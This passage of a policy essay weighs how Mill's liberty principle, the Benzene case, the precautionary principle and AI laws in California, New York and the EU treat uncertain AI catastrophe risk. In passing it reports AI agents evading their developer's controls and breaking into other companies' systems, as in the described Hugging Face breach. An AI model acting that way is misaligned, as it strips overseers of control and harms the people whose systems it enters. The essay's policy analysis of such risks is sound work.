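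A finding of significant risk also has stronger consequences than a finding of definite risk in Mill's sense. The statute requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances as far as feasible, so the agency must usually act once it finds a significant risk. Under Mill's principle, society may still decide that a definite risk is not worth suppressing.

Stevens's rule involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the chance of harm, such as one death in a thousand workers. The other is how sure the agency must be that the chance is that high, and Stevens required it to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". An agency can be 90% sure, for example, that a substance will kill one worker in a thousand. The rule therefore does not conflict with the Reserve case, where the judges acted although harm had not been shown to be more likely than not.

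The distinction changes how a regulator would use the AI estimates. Suppose a regulator had to show that AI poses a significant risk of extinction, defined as at least 1 in 1,000. It would need to show that the risk is more likely than not to be above that line, so the median estimate would matter more than the mean. In Bates's simulation of the path to an AI catastrophe, about half the results were above 3%, which would easily be enough. If the line were at 10%, the regulator would fail, even though the arithmetic mean of the results was close to 18.7%. A court would still have to decide whether the opinions of 42 people amount to substantial evidence, and a developer's lawyers would cite the D.C. Circuit's comments about wild guesses.

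A test that requires some measure of the risk also works poorly for dangers that nobody can measure well. *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, warns that such a test may fit climate change badly, for example where a regulator has to predict the economic effects of a different climate. The test would fit extinction from AI even worse. Mill's revised account of probability suggests a partial answer, since he thought an estimate could be legitimate without a record of past cases if the evidence warranted it, but the regulator would still have to produce that evidence.

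### The precautionary principle

International lawyers have a rule that seems to avoid this problem. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under its Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is the best-known form of the precautionary principle.

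In this form the principle rules out one excuse for doing nothing. It does not specify how likely the damage must be before a government has to act, or require a company to prove that its product is safe. In a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach might help to interpret their treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

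*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* extends the principle to AI. According to the article, precaution is now a general principle of international law, which binds states even where no treaty mentions it, and it has expanded from environmental threats to any threat to humanity's existence. Human rights law also requires states to protect the right to life by acting against threats to it. Scientists do not agree on the probability that AI will cause extinction, but the article claims that experts generally agree it is not zero. It concludes that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because the possible harm is so great.

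Several of these steps are open to challenge. The article acknowledges that lawyers still argue about what the principle requires, and moving from a declaration about the environment to a duty concerning software is a large step. The article also carelessly describes a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. It claims that these respondents put the odds of a species-ending catastrophe at 10% or more, but the survey asked whether they found a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible, not how likely it was, and a nuclear war would not necessarily end the species.

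The most serious difficulty is that "not zero" sets no lower limit. The one-in-a-billion risk in Stevens's glass of chlorinated water is not zero, and neither is the risk in nearly everything else people do. If any such risk obliges a state to act whenever the imagined harm is large enough, the state must act against every imaginable disaster of that size that can't be ruled out. The same duty would apply to the risks created by regulation, because a ban on some kinds of AI research might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a deadly plague. Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, arguing that they forbid both action and inaction.

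A defender can answer that the Rio wording sets a lower limit, though a vague one. Governments would hardly have written about a lack of "full" certainty if they had meant to cover cases with no evidence. The Reserve judges applied such a limit when they asked for a reasonable medical concern, which rested on a theory that doctors took seriously and on deaths that had already occurred among asbestos workers. If the principle requires that much, it can support action against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Whether it can also support action against extinction risk depends on how much weight the arguments for the unobserved steps deserve, which was the original question in dispute.

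Tokson argues that uncertainty should not prevent regulation, but he also accepts that policymakers could reject a rule if they judged that the benefits it would sacrifice outweighed the harms it would prevent, even though both are uncertain. This modest version of precaution is easier to defend than a duty to regulate any risk above zero.

### What the AI laws count as a risk

Legislators writing laws for the most capable AI models had to describe the danger without an agreed estimate of it. The table shows the wording that California, New York and the European Union chose.

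| Law | Harm | Words describing the risk | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind | "Foreseeable and material" | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or an AI acting on its own in ways that would be a serious crime for a human | "Unreasonable" | None |
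| The EU's AI Act (2024), rules on general-purpose models | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | None, but the Act defines risk as probability combined with severity |

California's definition fits the specificity reading best. Anyone can tell which harms it covers, because the legislature gave figures for them and listed the ways they must come about, including a model evading its developer's control. "Foreseeable" comes from negligence law, where a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that it might happen. This is a weaker requirement than the evidence reading's, since a harm can be foreseeable even if it has never occurred. "Material" presumably excludes remote chances, but the legislature did not say how likely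 a harm must be. Two developers who both put the chance of such an incident at 1 in 10,000 could disagree in good faith about whether the risk was material.

This vagueness may not matter much in practice, because a company's main duties depend on how much computation it used to train its models and whether it earns more than $500 million a year. A developer above both thresholds must publish its method for assessing catastrophic risks, whether it believes those risks are large or nonexistent. The legislature could therefore act without deciding whose estimate of the risks was right.

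Developers must also judge what is material when they report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got round its controls in July 2026. Deciding whether such behaviour increases the chance of 50 deaths means deciding how far small damage makes larger damage definite, and California has left developers and its own officials to do that case by case.

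The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A risk is normally unreasonable when it is too large for the benefits that come with it, so the wording combines likelihood, severity and usefulness in one judgement. Stevens and Mill, by contrast, both separate whether a risk exists from whether it is worth running. The legislature later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

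The European definition of systemic risk is much less specific. "Society as a whole" could include almost any loss that spreads, and Mill might well have grouped some of these losses with the harms that the Alliance's secretary blamed on the drink trade. The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 is more precise. Developers who sign it must assess four dangers in particular (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and estimate how great these risks are. They may give the estimates in words rather than numbers, but the code still comes closer to requiring a probability than either American law does.

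*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticises the AI Act for not directly confronting extinction. The Act's binding articles do not mention it directly, but its preamble mentions problems controlling models that behave in ways people do not intend.

The Act also puts the burden of proof on developers. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, counts as presenting systemic risk unless its developer convinces the Commission that it does not. OSHA had similarly presumed that benzene was dangerous and left industry to prove it safe. It lost in court because Congress had not given it that power, though Stevens noted that Congress had put the burden on companies in some other laws on toxic substances. The European legislators made that choice themselves, so a developer who thinks the danger from its model is close to zero has to prove it to a regulator and can't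 simply point out that the experts disagree.

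## What society may do about definite and indefinite risks

Suppose a regulator has convinced everybody that a new model creates a definite risk of large cyberattacks. On Mill's view, the regulator still has to decide whether to act. In chapter IV of *On Liberty* he says that society has jurisdiction over conduct that harms other people's interests, and that the question whether interfering would promote the general welfare then "becomes open to discussion". Society may decide on a prison sentence, a labelling rule, or no intervention.

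### From jurisdiction to interference

Mill's clearest example is trade. He says in chapter V that trade is a social act, so the seller's conduct in principle "comes within the jurisdiction of society". Governments once used this authority to fix prices and regulate manufacturing. He thinks these restraints were wrong "solely because" they did not produce the results that governments wanted. He does not object in principle to rules against adulterated goods, or to rules that make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs.

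This passage weakens the argument that disagreement among experts leaves society without jurisdiction over AI developers. A company that sells access to a model is trading, so society may consider regulating it even if nobody has shown that the model poses a definite risk. The "definite risk" clause matters more for models that a company keeps to itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes OpenAI's statement that one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype "never intended for public release".

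Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, argues that the liberty principle settles only when society may consider coercion, and that some interpreters have expected it to settle more than Mill intended. Which policy to choose is a separate question. Turner also quotes a passage from *Principles of Political Economy* in which Mill puts the burden of making the case on "the defenders of legal prohibitions". Even when the liberty principle allows a government to consider coercion, the government must therefore still show that its rule would do more good than harm.

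To show this, it has to know how much the rule would change the risk, and it can't learn that from an estimate of the risk alone. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A rule that eliminates a 1% risk reduces the danger ten times as much as a rule that cuts a 10% risk to 9.9%. Someone can therefore think AI very dangerous and still oppose a particular law, or think the danger modest and support one.

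In chapter I of *On Liberty*, Mill gives two reasons for leaving people alone even when they harm others. They may behave better if society trusts them, or controlling them may cause worse evils than it prevents. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is a reason of the second kind. Even if everyone agreed that the risk was definite, the claim would be just as relevant to whether society should interfere.

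Developers could also argue that they already have every incentive to be careful. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, explains in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* why this argument fails for the largest harms. He imagines a criminal using a model from Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, to do $5 trillion of damage. The company could not pay more than it is worth. If such an attack had a 1% chance of happening, the expected damage would be $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss would be at most $8 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, although society would gain if it spent several times as much.

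### Law and disapproval

A government can decide against a legal penalty for a definite risk without declaring the conduct innocent, since Mill also allows punishment by opinion. Where society should not punish at all, Mill says the person's own conscience should "step into the vacant judgment seat" and judge him more strictly because nobody else can.

In chapter IV Mill includes "selfish abstinence from defending them against injury" among the wrongs to others that deserve moral condemnation. A developer that found its agents inside a stranger's computers and kept quiet would deserve blame on this ground, even if no law required it to report the break-in.

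The liberty principle limits organised disapproval as well as law, so if the risk of extinction is not definite, people may not set out to make AI developers miserable because of it. They may still refuse to work for a developer, buy from its competitors, publish their reasons for fear and try to change its managers' minds.

In September 2026, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once and to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for more capable systems. This was an attempt at persuasion, but the sponsors write laws, so a developer could reasonably treat it as a warning of what they may do next.

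### What society may compel before a risk is definite

Mill also lets society compel people who have done nothing wrong. His examples in chapter I include giving evidence in court, saving a life, and bearing a fair share of the common defence or of "any other joint work necessary to the interest of the society". In chapter IV he adds that everyone must bear a share, fixed "on some equitable principle", of the work and sacrifice needed to defend society's members from injury.

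These duties support an argument for making developers disclose what they know about a risk that nobody has yet shown to be definite. A court calls witnesses to find out whether someone has committed a crime, so it has to call them before it knows the answer. A witness is not accused of anything and loses only time and some privacy. Developers are in a similar position because they hold the records of what their models did in tests, and outsiders cannot judge the danger without those records. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, says that democratic decisions about AI are impossible if the public and policymakers lack this kind of information.

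Mill's rules for selling poison are also useful here. He would let the law require a warning label, since no buyer can wish not to know that a drug is poisonous. The seller might also have to record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the purpose the buyer gave. Mill calls such records "preappointed evidence", a phrase from Jeremy Bentham. They are made before any crime so that the police can trace the criminal afterwards. Mill rejects a compulsory medical certificate because it would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

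Mill would let the state require sellers of poison to keep a register of sales, even though nobody has shown that any particular customer is dangerous. But poison is known to kill, so the example supports reporting rules for models with proven hacking skills much better than it supports rules based only on the possibility of extinction.

At the end of *On Liberty* Mill recommends spreading power as widely as efficiency allows, together with "the greatest possible centralisation of information". He wants a central body with "a right to know all that is done", which would pass on what people learn in one place to everyone else but have little power beyond making local officers obey the law. The passage closely resembles the case for AI reporting, but it describes how a government should supervise its own local officials. Mill also wants the state to collect and circulate the experience of individuals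 and voluntary associations, but he does not say that it may force them to provide it.

The objection to compulsory disclosure is that it allows coercion before a risk is definite. If the witness argument were enough to justify it, a parish could make the spendthrift open his account books every year, because he may end up on relief and only he knows how fast the money is going. Mill would surely have rejected this, given his warning about governments' power to prevent crime. Courts also question witnesses only about a particular case. And officials who have collected reports about a danger may start looking for ways to use them.

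This is a good objection to a general duty to report on any danger a government can imagine. It is weaker against a duty that applies only when there is some positive evidence, such as the evidence that AI agents evade oversight, and only to people whose business already affects the public. The spendthrift meets neither condition. Disclosure also leaves customers free to use a model, and Mill objects to product bans mainly because they infringe the buyer's liberty.

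### The evidence dilemma

Governments want early disclosure because good evidence about AI may arrive too late to be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than researchers can establish what risks they pose. A government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, and one that waits may leave people unprotected.

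More information can sometimes make the choice easier. Suppose a regulator thinks a new model is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.01% chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. Holding the model back for a year would remove the danger but cause 1,000 deaths by delaying medical research. Releasing it would cause 5,050 deaths on average, so without more information the regulator should delay. If a test could show which probability is right, the regulator would release the model when the danger was low, with 100 expected deaths, and delay it otherwise, with 1,000. The average is 550, so the test would save 450 lives on average compared with always delaying.

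The test is valuable only because its result can change the decision. Nobody can test the later steps towards extinction, so a government could collect reports for years and still have to make the same choice about that danger with little more evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. A reader of their essay replied that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. That is fair, because testing policies only against the lowest estimate amounts to choosing them as if that estimate were correct.

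Incident reports are useful whether the risk is negligible or high. If extinction is practically impossible, they still help companies find break-ins, as when Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. If extinction is likely, they give some warning, though anyone who believes this will think them far from sufficient. A pause is a bad policy if the risk is negligible, because it sacrifices a great deal and prevents nothing. No policy that forbids dangerous research is likely to be worthwhile at every estimate of the risk between zero and 20%.

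### Matching measures to dangers

The table applies Mill's principles to the main proposals, showing the burdens each would impose and what a government would have to establish before adopting it.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | What a government has to show | Dangers it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Developers lose time and some secrecy | Some positive evidence of danger, and that developers hold information about it | All of them, including loss of control |
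| Outside testing | Developers lose time and must open their systems to strangers | That testers can measure the ability in question | Cyberattacks, weapons, agents that escape control |
| Limits on release | Buyers lose access | A definite risk from that model, and that the limit would reduce it | Cyberattacks, perhaps biological weapons |
| A pause in development | Developers, buyers and anyone who would have benefited from new models | A definite risk of enormous harm, that milder measures would fail, and that rivals would also stop | Extinction, if somebody could show that the risk is definite |
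| A charge for imposing risk | Developers, and buyers through higher prices | A probability that people accept as a basis for the price | Any danger with an agreed probability |

Mill's plan for schools suggests a way to organise outside testing of AI models. He wanted the state to make parents educate their children and to check the results by public examination, without running most schools itself. Examiners were to test only facts, so on disputed subjects they could ask only who holds which opinion and on what grounds. A government could similarly require AI developers to have independent firms test their models and to publish their own estimates of extinction risk with their reasons, without endorsing any of the estimates.

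Ball proposes something close to this. He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including pauses, bans and rules against algorithmic discrimination, and he is sceptical of extinction risk. But he supports a limited role for the state in preventing catastrophes caused by people who misuse AI, because some systems might already help criminals attack hospitals, banks and power plants. He would put private institutions between the state and the developers. He expects national security officials to try to seize control of the technology once they understand it, and he thinks people who fear this should define the state's role first. His position shows that people who disagree completely about extinction risk can agree on a law about cyberattacks.

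On Turner's reading, Mill assigns each decision to the most competent party available, and competence includes public spirit as well as expertise. This explains why neither the state nor the companies should do the testing alone. Developers know their models best but profit from a favourable result, while officials have less to gain but may not understand the models. Private testers could combine expertise with impartiality, provided that the developers who pay them cannot choose lenient ones.

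Limits on release are harder to justify because they restrict buyers. Mill says that a government could rightly ban poison if people used it only for murder, but that it must allow for innocent and useful purposes. Most people who want a powerful model have such purposes. Keeping a record of who uses a model's most dangerous abilities is like the register of poison sales that Mill accepted. Requiring every user to prove a legitimate need, however, is closer to the medical certificate that he rejected.

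The US government had already used such limits by the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer parts of it only to restricted groups. Officials had found that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The cyber risk may well have justified both decisions, but Nolan reports that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a government explain itself to the people whose freedom it limits applies fully here.

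A government can avoid many of these difficulties by restricting a developer because of its record, as Mill would restrict a drinker who has been violent. Mill would also let the authorities withdraw a publican's licence if breaches of the peace kept happening through the publican's "connivance or incapacity". Likewise, if a developer's agents repeatedly break into other companies, a government could stop the developer from running certain tests until it has better controls, and would not need a forecast of extinction to justify this.

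### Preparing for a pause

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not request a pause. They warn that AI systems may soon speed up AI research so much that people can no longer understand or control the results, and they say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

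The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one count based on LinkedIn employee numbers, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division signed. Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, also signed. He said he did not know whether AI development would ever have to slow down, but that having no plan for a slowdown would be negligent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had come to a similar view after the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

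Preparing to slow down requires much less evidence than slowing down. It restricts nobody yet, and Mill might have counted it as joint work for the common defence. It would partly ease the evidence dilemma, since a government that already knew how to verify a pause could more safely wait longer before ordering one. The main objection is that a government with the tools to stop AI research will be tempted to use them on weak grounds. Mill thought adding unnecessarily to a government's power was a great evil in itself, so an opponent could fairly ask for legal limits on such tools before anybody builds them.

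Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the letter is too weak. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. His range leaves out everyone who puts the chance below 2%, including the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament. Engineers can also inspect a bridge, and drivers can usually take another route. But he is right that authorities do not normally wait for engineers to agree before closing a bridge that many of them think will fall.

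In chapter V, Mill considers a man about to cross a bridge that has been found to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. If there is only a danger that the bridge will fall, they should warn him and let him choose. An AI developer cannot rely on this example to argue that it should only be warned, because Mill's man risks only his own life, and most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have not chosen to take the risk.

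Some campaigners want a ban now. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes an October 2025 statement by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. This reverses the argument from disagreement, under which society may not act until the experts agree that there is a danger. While the experts remain divided, the choice between these rules settles whether to ban development, without any further evidence. Mill put the burden of proof on those who defend prohibitions, which favours the developers, though he was not thinking of conduct that might kill everybody.

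### Charging for the risk

Ordinary liability insurance is useless against extinction because nobody would be left to claim, so Soares has also proposed that AI developers make advance payments to everyone they endanger in return for being allowed to take the risk. He compares this with aircraft, where people on the ground could in principle charge a tiny sum for the tiny chance that a plane crashes on them. He does not expect any country to manage such a scheme, and he supports an international shutdown of AI development enforced by states.

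Compensating people for the risk fits Mill's principles in one respect, because he thinks people should be free to act in ways that affect others only with their free consent. But a payment that people cannot refuse does not secure their consent, and some of the eight billion people at risk would refuse any amount.

The larger difficulty is agreeing on the probability of extinction. Suppose everyone accepted a price of $10 million per life. At a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the developer would owe each person $10, or $80 billion in total. At 0.01% it would owe $8 trillion, ten times what Ball said Anthropic was worth. At 1% it would owe $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Mill says of taxes on drink that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to people who cannot afford the new price. The lowest of these charges might be serious but bearable, while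 the other two would be bans. Whoever set the charge would therefore first have to decide which experts to believe.
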